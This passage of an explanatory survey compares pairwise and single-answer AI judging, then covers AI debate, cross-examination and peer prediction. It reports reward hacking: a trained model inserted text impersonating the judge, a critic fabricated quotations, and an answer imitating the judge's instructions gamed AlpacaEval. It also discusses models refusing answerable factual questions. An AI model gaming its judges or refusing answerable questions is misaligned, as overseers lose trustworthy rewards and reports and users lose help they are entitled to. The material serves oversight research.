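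*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to work out when comparing two answers is better than scoring them separately. If each single score has a random error of size *s*, the difference between two scores has an error of √2 × *s*, so a direct comparison is better if its error, σ, is smaller than that. Suppose *s* and σ are both 1 and the answers are one point apart. Two separate scores then put the answers in the right order 76% of the time, and a direct comparison does so 84% of the time. But σ isn't always small, so researchers have to measure it for each judge.

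Judges may also consistently use different scales. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, point out that 3.5 stars is excellent for a restaurant on the Japanese site Tabelog, while 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States. They gave eight automatic judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Four were chat models, and four were reward models, which output a number for the quality of an answer. The chat models' average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian and French were near the bottom. In general, languages with less text on the web got higher scores.

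This shift matters whenever an answer has to score above a fixed threshold. In a safety test with one threshold for all languages, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. It still ranked the better answer of a pair higher 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One bad answer, which accepted the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", failed in English but passed in Ukrainian.

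The reward models scored each answer separately, however, and pairwise accuracy only records whether the better answer got the higher score. Subtracting one score from the other removes the shift, just as it removed the effect of question difficulty in forecasting. An evaluator can therefore get this benefit of comparison without showing the judge both answers at once, as long as the same judge scores both in the same language.

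Scores can be useful even when nothing is known about the judges' scales. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, dispute the common belief that in this case only the order of each judge's scores contains information. They imagine two papers and two reviewers, with each reviewer reading one paper chosen at random. Neither reviewer can rank the papers, so anyone relying on rankings has to guess which is better and is right half the time.

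Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it leads by 0.7. If the strict reviewer gets it, it trails by 0.3. Always choosing the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. Wang and Shah instead choose the paper with the higher score with probability

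½ × (1 + *gap*/(1 + *gap*)),

and the other paper otherwise. This is right 71% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second, or 54.5% on average. It works because the gap is wider when it favors the better paper, provided that neither reviewer would ever score the worse paper higher. They prove that the rule beats guessing for every pair of scales, and that no rule without randomness can do so.

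The gain is small, and in this model a single reviewer who read both papers would always rank them correctly. So the result is useful when nobody can compare the two papers, but it isn't a reason to avoid comparing them when someone can.

### How much accuracy comparing adds

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,423 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and knowledge of local facts. Eight models graded 1,766 of the pairs, either one answer at a time or both at once, and their grades determined whether the first answer had won, lost or tied. Seeing both answers made these results more accurate by 10 to 18 percentage points for every model, with GPT-4.1 rising from 42% to 59%. Giving the models three graded examples with each single answer hardly helped.

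The judges in this experiment still gave each answer its own grade, and the grades became more accurate. The second answer seems to have helped the judges by giving them something to compare against. But the native speakers had also seen the two answers together, which may have favored judges who did the same. Even the best judge disagreed with people on four in ten pairs.

Much of the benefit of comparing comes from avoiding ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to Arena prompts. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 60% of the pairs tied. When it was asked which answer was better, with ties still allowed, it called only 4% of the pairs ties. If each tie counts as half right, comparing raised its agreement with the reference scores from 61% to 81%.

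Landesberg also found that GPT-5's direct choice was right on 78.5% of the pairs that it had scored equally but that the reference scores separated. GPT-5 could tell those answers apart, but its scores were too coarse to reflect the differences. Its accuracy was 66% when the gap between the answers was small and 94% when it was large. Scoring answers one at a time did better when GPT-5 had to find the best of four on a fixed budget, where comparing every pair takes six calls to the judge instead of four.

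Better instructions can also reduce ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) presents a method for finding which features of a text influence people's choices. When the judge gave single scores, the ratings clustered between 5 and 7 out of 10 unless the researchers defined the scale and steered the judge away from the middle. Comparisons needed no scale, but they took 32,000 calls instead of 2,400.

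A weak judge gains less than the headline figures suggest. Zhao and colleagues had the model Qwen3-14B judge 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Its single scores were close to useless. An extra point from the experts raised its score by only 0.028 points on average, and 42% of its scores were 3s. When it compared two pieces directly, it was right 55% of the time if the experts' ratings were one point apart, 64% if they were two or three points apart, and 56% if they were four points apart. (There were only 53 pairs with the widest gap, too few to tell 56% from a coin toss.)

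Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparing two answers is 4.5 times less noisy than scoring them one at a time. In Thurstone's formula, that ratio corresponds to getting 55% of the closest pairs right by comparing and 51% by scoring, so the judge was poor in both formats.

Comparing answers isn't always better than scoring them one at a time. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested judges on replies to hateful posts and found no significant difference between the two formats. Many of the judges gave every reply the same score, so their individual scores contained no information. But Qwen 2.5 72B, which did vary its scores, agreed with people noticeably better on the coherence of replies when it scored them one at a time than when it compared them.

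A tie can also be the correct verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10. The model still picked winners when it had to choose, but for many of the questions where the scores were nearly equal, it picked a different winner when it judged the same pair again.

### Dressing up the worse answer

When two answers are equally good, a judge that still looks for a winner can be misled by a system that bluffs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to make the losing answer sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, while leaving the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The rewritten answer beat the original winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two, and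 in about 9% when it scored them one at a time.

All three kinds of rewriting worked about equally well. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, and those with 70 billion parameters or more were hardly better than those with 3 billion. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models as judges, partly because those models strongly favored answers in a particular position. This bias can't arise when a judge sees one answer at a time. To reduce it in the other judges, they showed them every pair in both orders and combined the results, which doubles the number of judgments.

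A judge that gave every answer a 4 would never change its verdict, so a low rate of changed verdicts isn't always a good sign. Tripathi and colleagues addressed this with a test in which a computer could check which answer was better. Each of 400 prompts came with three rules about format, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. One answer followed all three rules, and the other broke at least one. Before either answer was altered, comparisons and single scores both usually identified the better one. When the researchers made the worse answer sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. Single scores stayed about as accurate as before.

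Tripathi and colleagues tested the same trick on rankings by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. The models climbed sharply in a ranking built from comparisons, but a ranking built from single scores changed much less.

These experiments used model judges from 2024 or earlier, and today's judges are much stronger. GPT-4o's small loss in Jeong and colleagues' test suggests that the difference between the formats may shrink as judges improve, though the larger models in Tripathi and colleagues' test didn't show this. Neither experiment used human judges, but Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complicated choices by using only part of the information.

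### When style decides

Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its quality plus a small bonus for sounding confident. Carol's and Bob's answers both deserve 5.1 out of 7, and Bob's tone adds 0.2. If the judge scores the answers in whole numbers, both round to 5, but if it has to choose between them, it picks Bob's because they differ only in tone.

If Bob's answer really were better by 0.2, the scores would still tie and Bob would still win the comparison. Comparing makes small differences visible whether or not they matter, so it can help with ordinary answers and hurt with deceptive ones. Tripathi and colleagues found this with answers that followed all the format rules equally well. A tie was correct for every pair, and single scores tied on 85% to 93% of them, but direct comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%.

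Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because Jeong and colleagues used finer scores for the deceptive answers and scoring them one at a time still did better. They suggest that a judge who sees one answer checks it against the instruction, while a judge who sees two is drawn to the most obvious difference between them. Similarly, an interviewer comparing two candidates for an engineering job may prefer the more fluent one to the better engineer.

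They also asked judges that compared two answers to explain each one's strengths and weaknesses before deciding, and read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but still chose it. Asking for an explanation didn't make GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o more accurate on deceptive answers.

It helped to have the judge write about each answer separately before comparing them with those notes in view, a method Jeong and colleagues call PrePair. On deceptive answers, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%, about the same as scoring answers one at a time. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. On ordinary answers, PrePair kept most of the advantage of comparing, although GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 lost two to three points. The method needs an extra call for each answer, but the evaluator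 can reuse the notes when the same answer appears in other pairs.

A single judge's comparisons can also contradict each other, much as the votes on Rock, Paper and Scissors did. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 11% of samples when the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and in 8% when it was a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores given one at a time can't contradict each other in this way, because numbers have an order.

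### Overconfident models and rare disasters

A comparison usually records which system won but not by how much. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) show in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* how this can favor overconfident models. They studied classifiers, such as programs that give the probability that a comment is toxic, and counted the classifier whose probability was closer to the correct label as the winner.

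Suppose one classifier always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Another always gives 90% to the label it picks and is right 95% of the time. Whenever the first is right, it wins, because 100% is closer to the truth than 90%. So it wins 80% of the comparisons, even though its Brier score is 0.20 and the better classifier's is 0.05. In Levtsov and Ustalov's data, classifiers that gave extreme probabilities rose in the ranking for this reason. On the toxic comments, the ranking from comparisons correlated slightly negatively with accuracy.

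This finding is about stated probabilities and doesn't show that confident prose wins in the same way. Levtsov and Ustalov add that it seems hard to change a text so that it does better in comparisons but not by other measures. Tripathi and colleagues' assertive answers suggest that it is easier when a language model does the judging. (Levtsov and Ustalov used a formula to measure how close each text was to a correct one.)

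In another experiment, which matters more for chatbots, they ruined 5% of a system's texts by adding long strings of random characters. Scores based on the number of wrong words or characters put the damaged systems near the bottom. The ranking from comparisons barely changed, since a system can lose 5% of its contests badly and still win most of the others. A medical chatbot that gives slightly better advice than its rival 95% of the time, but misses a bleed around the brain the other 5%, would win 95% of comparisons. An evaluator who cares about such failures needs a score that penalizes them heavily.

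### Correcting for length and style

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and evaluators can correct for this statistically. AlpacaEval 2.0 is an automatic test in which a model compares a system's answers with those of a reference system. It includes a second win rate, which estimates how often the system would win if both answers were equally long. Arena has made a similar correction for length and formatting since 2024.

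Correcting for length can change the result a great deal. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model by having it compete against others, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33% to 51%. After the correction, it rose only from 34% to 38%, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. This happened even though they had tried to keep the model from winning through length by giving no reward for an answer more than 300 words longer than its opponent's.

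Correcting for length doesn't stop other tricks. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote a fixed text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, and submitted it as the answer to every question. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5% after the length correction. Scoring one answer at a time didn't stop the attack either, since the same method scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

### Rewards from comparisons

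Training tests a judge much harder than an evaluation does. If a developer rewards a model for a judge's approval, the model can learn over thousands of rounds to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and one sign of it is that the judge's scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that rewards from comparisons reduce reward hacking. They trained an image generator with a method that scores several generated images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Two images that score 3.01 and 2.99 get the same rewards as two that score 4 and 2, because their standard deviation is tiny. The generator therefore learns as much from a meaningless difference as from a large one.

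Wang and colleagues replaced each image's score with the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group. Generators they trained on single scores drifted toward oversaturated or unnaturally dark images, while the one trained on comparisons didn't. It also followed prompts better, scoring 69.5 on their benchmark, compared with 63.6 for the best generator trained on single scores.

But the comparing judge was a different model, which reasoned before it decided, so the improvement may be due to the judge and not the format. Win rates can also magnify small differences. If eight images are equally good and the judge slightly but consistently favors dark ones, the darkest image wins all seven of its comparisons and gets the highest possible reward.

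*ReinDriveGen* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison because its two judges of generated driving scenes used the same underlying vision model. The judge that saw two images at once predicted preferences correctly 95% of the time, against 91% for the one that scored images singly. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small language models judged single pieces of reasoning almost at random but were much more reliable with pairs. These results show that comparing can give a more accurate reward, but not how accurate that reward remains once a model has learned to exploit it.

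Competing for a judge's approval can itself lead to reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Math suits this test because the researchers could check answers that the judge couldn't. When the judge saw one solution at a time, its approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution reduced the problem, but only when the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote much more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts.

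Zhao and colleagues got mixed results, although they present them as a clear win for comparisons. After 500 training steps, their model reached 37.4% on AlpacaEval's length-corrected measure with single scores as the reward. Training it to beat one fixed opponent gave 35.8% with the best of three larger Qwen models and 31.9% with a Llama model. Repeatedly choosing opponents of similar strength gave 38.0%, slightly better than single scores. The judges differed here too.

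A theoretical result may explain why neither format always wins. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study how to learn a reward from numerical ratings, either by predicting the ratings themselves or by predicting the differences between ratings for the same prompt. They write the true reward as

*r*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*) + *b*(*x*),

where *x* is the prompt and *a* is the answer. The term *b*(*x*) shifts the ratings of all answers to a prompt equally, as the language did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Taking differences removes it completely, which helps if the shift is large and the model being trained can't represent it. If the shift is small, taking differences can throw away useful information and make the estimate noisier. For linear models, Lee and colleagues prove that either method can be better, depending on the data.

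Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation during training. A group of 8 answers needs 8 single scores but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026) therefore uses comparisons to train the judge and single scores to reward the image generator. Comparing each answer with only a few others would take less computation, but its reward would then depend on which others were chosen.

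Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge that graded two answers side by side to improve a small Qwen model's command of many languages. Human raters and automatic judges both found that the model's answers had improved, but the automatic judges put the gain about 0.6 points higher than the human raters did.

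## Can one AI system expose another by debate or questioning?

A judge who sees two answers side by side still has to find the mistakes alone. If the systems can challenge each other's answers, the judge may only need to settle one small point they disagree on. Computer scientists have proved that this works for calculations, and AI researchers hope to do the same with arguments.

### Refereeing a calculation

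Suppose Alice needs the result of a million-step calculation that is too long for her own computer. She sends it to two servers with different owners, and they return different results. Alice asks each server what its memory contained after step 500,000. If the replies differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and if they match, it began in the second. She then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds she has narrowed the disagreement to a single step, where the servers agree on what the memory contained before it but not after. She carries out that step herself and sees which server is wrong.

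Bob can't avoid detection by lying about intermediate results. His server and Carol's started from the same data and ended with different results, so whatever he reports for the midpoint, the two servers will agree at the start of one half of the computation and disagree at its end.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) proves that Alice can determine the right result as long as at least one server is honest, even if she doesn't know which. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds. The servers can send short fingerprints of their memory instead of the whole memory, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two different memories with the same fingerprint. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on real cloud servers.

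According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), methods for checking competing servers are simpler and much more efficient than methods for checking a single untrusted server, and one of the methods for competing servers is in commercial use. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) reports that for some calculations, a one-round check using several servers is secure even against cheaters with unlimited computing power. All known one-round checks of a single server assume that the cheater's computing power is limited.

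The method needs a calculation that always gives the same result. If it involves random choices, two honest servers can disagree at every step. If both servers make the same mistake, Alice has no dispute to settle.

### From calculations to arguments

The debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 applies the same idea to arguments. In their example, Alice is deciding where to go on vacation. Bob suggests Alaska and Carol suggests Bali. Bob objects that Alice's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Carol replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Bob can't answer that, Alice can decide on this point alone, without hearing about beaches or temperatures. The full case for Bali may include thousands of points and counterpoints, but two strong debaters will follow the line of argument that matters most.

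Some debates can use halving directly. There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. If Bob claims there are 78,500, he has to say how many lie in each half, perhaps 41,540 below 500,000 and 36,960 above. His two numbers must add up to his total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Carol says which. After about 20 rounds of this, they disagree about a single number, and Alice can check whether it is prime without having to count anything.

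To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer only fairly easy questions by itself. If one debater makes a statement *x* and the other replies with *y*, the first can win on question *q* if there is an *x* that makes *H* accept whatever *y* is. With more statements, the condition for winning becomes

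∃*x*<sub>1</sub> ∀*x*<sub>2</sub> ∃*x*<sub>3</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

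The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies *H* without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach this limit. The assumption about computing power is a particular problem for the honest debater, which might need exponentially many steps to work out its best reply. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. But the debaters then have to write out a complete argument that a person could check, so they lose the advantage of discussing only one small part.

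### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater may know that its opponent's argument is wrong without being able to say where. This is the main theoretical objection to debate, and Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. It also came up in their experiments with human debaters.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but no published method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Bob claims that it is prime. He divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Carol has to guess which. If she guesses right, Bob divides that range into ten more. Her chance of having picked the false claim every time is 10% after one round and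 1% after two, so she almost always loses. The difficulty of factoring, which exposed a bluffer in Fortnow and Vohra's forecasting test, protects Bob here.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Carol doesn't have to find the flaw. Bob, the prover, still breaks his claim into smaller ones. Carol, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Bob then picks one of these claims and says whether her estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Bob gains in proportion to Carol's error if he named the right direction, and loses if he named the wrong one.

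In the example, Carol can say that the number is certainly not prime and still give each of Bob's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Bob picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, he can expect to gain

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob also gets zero for saying that the probability is too high. He can profit only if he knows where the flaw is, and then he can't claim that it is too hard to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Carol can always find probabilities that Bob can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than he does. Suitable probabilities were also easy to produce in the calibration test, which let a forecaster who knew nothing pass, but in this debate that ease helps the honest side.

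The guarantee that an honest prover can win requires that the prover can answer every smaller claim in its own argument and that the argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug are favorable. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 20 claims to be true, ρ is 20, because a 5% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure.

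If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. With ρ at 4 and an argument five levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/4,096, although the final round alone can be worth 1. The bound on Carol's effort includes a factor of 64 if Bob makes two smaller claims at a time, and about a billion if he makes ten. These are worst-case figures, and actual debates might need much less effort. A July 2026 version corrects the original theorem, whose definition of stability didn't work.

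### Judges who haven't read the text

The first debate experiments used judges that lacked information. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit an image showed. Both could see the whole image, but the judge, a simple classifier, saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them.

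Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with text. Two copies of a language model read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. In the comparison setup, called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. That answer was wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer from two options.

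| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judges learned almost nothing from questioning a single adviser, because trusting every adviser would have given them the right answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors that people made in an earlier experiment to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

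Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with debate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

Much of this benefit came from giving judges information they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with 128 questions for each. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine, but it clearly beat judges working without help only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Judges who could read the article did better alone than with a debate. On the other tasks, where the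 judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

The single adviser in these experiments was also a weak comparison for debate, because it had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the adviser chose its answer. The judge found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose the answer and an opponent argued against it, the judge was slightly less likely to accept correct choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

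### Judges who know less

Debate can also help a judge that has all the information but is less capable than the debaters, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged the solution. Neither debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

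Adding a critic to an adviser that defended its own solution helped the judge in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In one of these pairs, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't have the same effect in the programming pairs where the researchers tried it.

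In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judge also checked solutions less often. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after hearing an adviser, it had checked the solution itself in 82% of cases, compared with 31% when a critic joined the debate. Instead, it summarized what each side said. Five pairs are too few to prove a rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable ones. Still, an evaluator can measure beforehand whether the critic recognizes wrong solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough for a single verdict.

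Human judges who know little about a topic have benefited too, but from a low starting point. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 improved from 63.2% to 70.1% accuracy after a debate, while those who heard one adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used obscure scientific topics and recruited judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser had no significant effect. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

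Even so, 57.6% isn't far above a coin toss. Among the AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### When debaters learn to win

A debater can win without being right if the judge responds to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, jargon, extra length or a strong first impression. These changes moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may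 matter less. But training a system to win debates would also favor the tactics that sway judges.

In the 2026 math experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without a critic learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions before a third of the training was over. When trained with a critic limited to short replies, the model didn't develop these tricks, and its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training with an answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed nearly half the gap.

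When the judge saw two solutions without any debate, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Criticism did reduce gaming in this experiment.

The critic didn't become honest either. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, but it followed the reward for defeating them. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the first model of misreading the problem. Letting the first model reply nearly restored its accuracy to the level it reached with the stronger judge. Replies made no difference with the stronger judge, so their value seems to depend on how much the judge can check alone.

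### Cross-examination and auditor models

A questioner may be able to expose a false claim without knowing the truth. *LM vs LM* (Roi Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proposed having one language model cross-examine another about a claim it had made. A model that invents a fact may contradict it when asked about related facts, so the examiner asks several rounds of questions and looks for inconsistencies. Questions can also force a debater to define a vague term before it can change the meaning to suit its argument.

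OpenAI's o3 model was once asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of the poet Asa Benveniste. It replied that they hadn't, since he had died in 1990, which implied that there had been allegations. An examiner could have asked what they were. But consistent answers can still be false, since a model that has learned a false date from its training data may repeat it every time. Questions also don't always help the judge. In preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on its accuracy.

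An auditor model writes scenarios, gives them to another system and examines its replies. Comparing those replies with a rival's can show the auditor where to look for problems. Anthropic describes a project that generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which models had to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. The researchers used the scenarios to find contradictions and ambiguities in a developer's written rules for its models. An auditor can use disagreements to pick the few scenarios that a person should review, though a disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

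### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. The tests were still absolute evaluations, but each was run by a rival company that could ask questions the model's developer hadn't prepared for. Anthropic said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for tests.

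Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model appeared seriously misaligned. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, so it did not favor its own model in that comparison. It found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini somewhat more worrying than either Claude model.

However, the tests may have been easier for Claude, because OpenAI (2025) had developed many of them by looking for weaknesses in its own models. But on one test, its automatic grader made more mistakes with the Claude models, because they often declined requests in subtle ways that it marked as failures. OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

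The models differed most clearly in how often they refused to answer factual questions. OpenAI tested them without web search on questions about real people and on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused as many as 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often, and o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also more false ones.

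OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty, and there is some support for this. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of questions about music, one of the hardest topics for nearly all the models, but only 33% of questions about history, one of the easiest. Yet on SimpleQA, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If the Claude models had known as much as o3 and refused only when they were unsure, the answers they did give should have been right more often than o3's. So they either knew less or refused questions they could have answered. Opus 4, for instance, said it had no reliable information about the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, while o3 wrote a correct biography.

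When two systems have the same ratio of right to wrong answers, which one is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose both are right on half the questions they answer, but the first answers 30 out of 100 and the second answers 96. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, the second wins by 48 points to 15. If a wrong answer loses one point, both score zero. If it loses three, the first wins with −30 points against −96.

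## Can AI systems be scored against each other without known answers?

Debate and cross-examination leave the final decision to a judge. *Peer prediction* needs neither a judge nor an answer key, because it scores a system by how well its answers help predict another system's answers to the same questions. Economists developed it to reward people for giving honest opinions that nobody can check. Two systems that know the truth will tend to agree, but so will two systems that always say yes, so the score must not reward agreement that requires no knowledge.

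### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Alice pays students in an online course to grade each other's essays as good or bad. If she pays them for agreeing, they can all call every essay good without reading any. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement she would expect anyway. On average, a pair of graders earns

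P(same answer to the same question) − P(same answer to different questions).

To estimate the second term, Alice can compare Bob's answer to one question with Carol's answer to another.

Now suppose Bob and Carol are AI systems answering yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Bob's answer to one question matches Carol's answer to a different question 50% of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

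If Bob always says yes, he matches Carol half the time whether or not they are answering the same question, so he scores 0. He also scores 0 if he guesses. If both always say yes, they agree on everything, but the second term is then also 1, so they still score 0.

In general, if a share *h* of the questions have the answer yes, and the two systems are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, they score

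2*h*(1 − *h*) × (2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1).

If 90% of the answers are yes, two systems that are each right 80% of the time score only about 0.06, because they would often agree by chance. By the same formula, a peer doesn't have to be very accurate to rank systems correctly. On balanced questions, against a peer that is right 80% of the time, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 0.24 and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.18. Against a peer that is right only 60% of the time, the same two systems score 0.08 and 0.06. The order is the same, but the gap is a third as large, so Alice needs roughly nine times as many questions to detect it.

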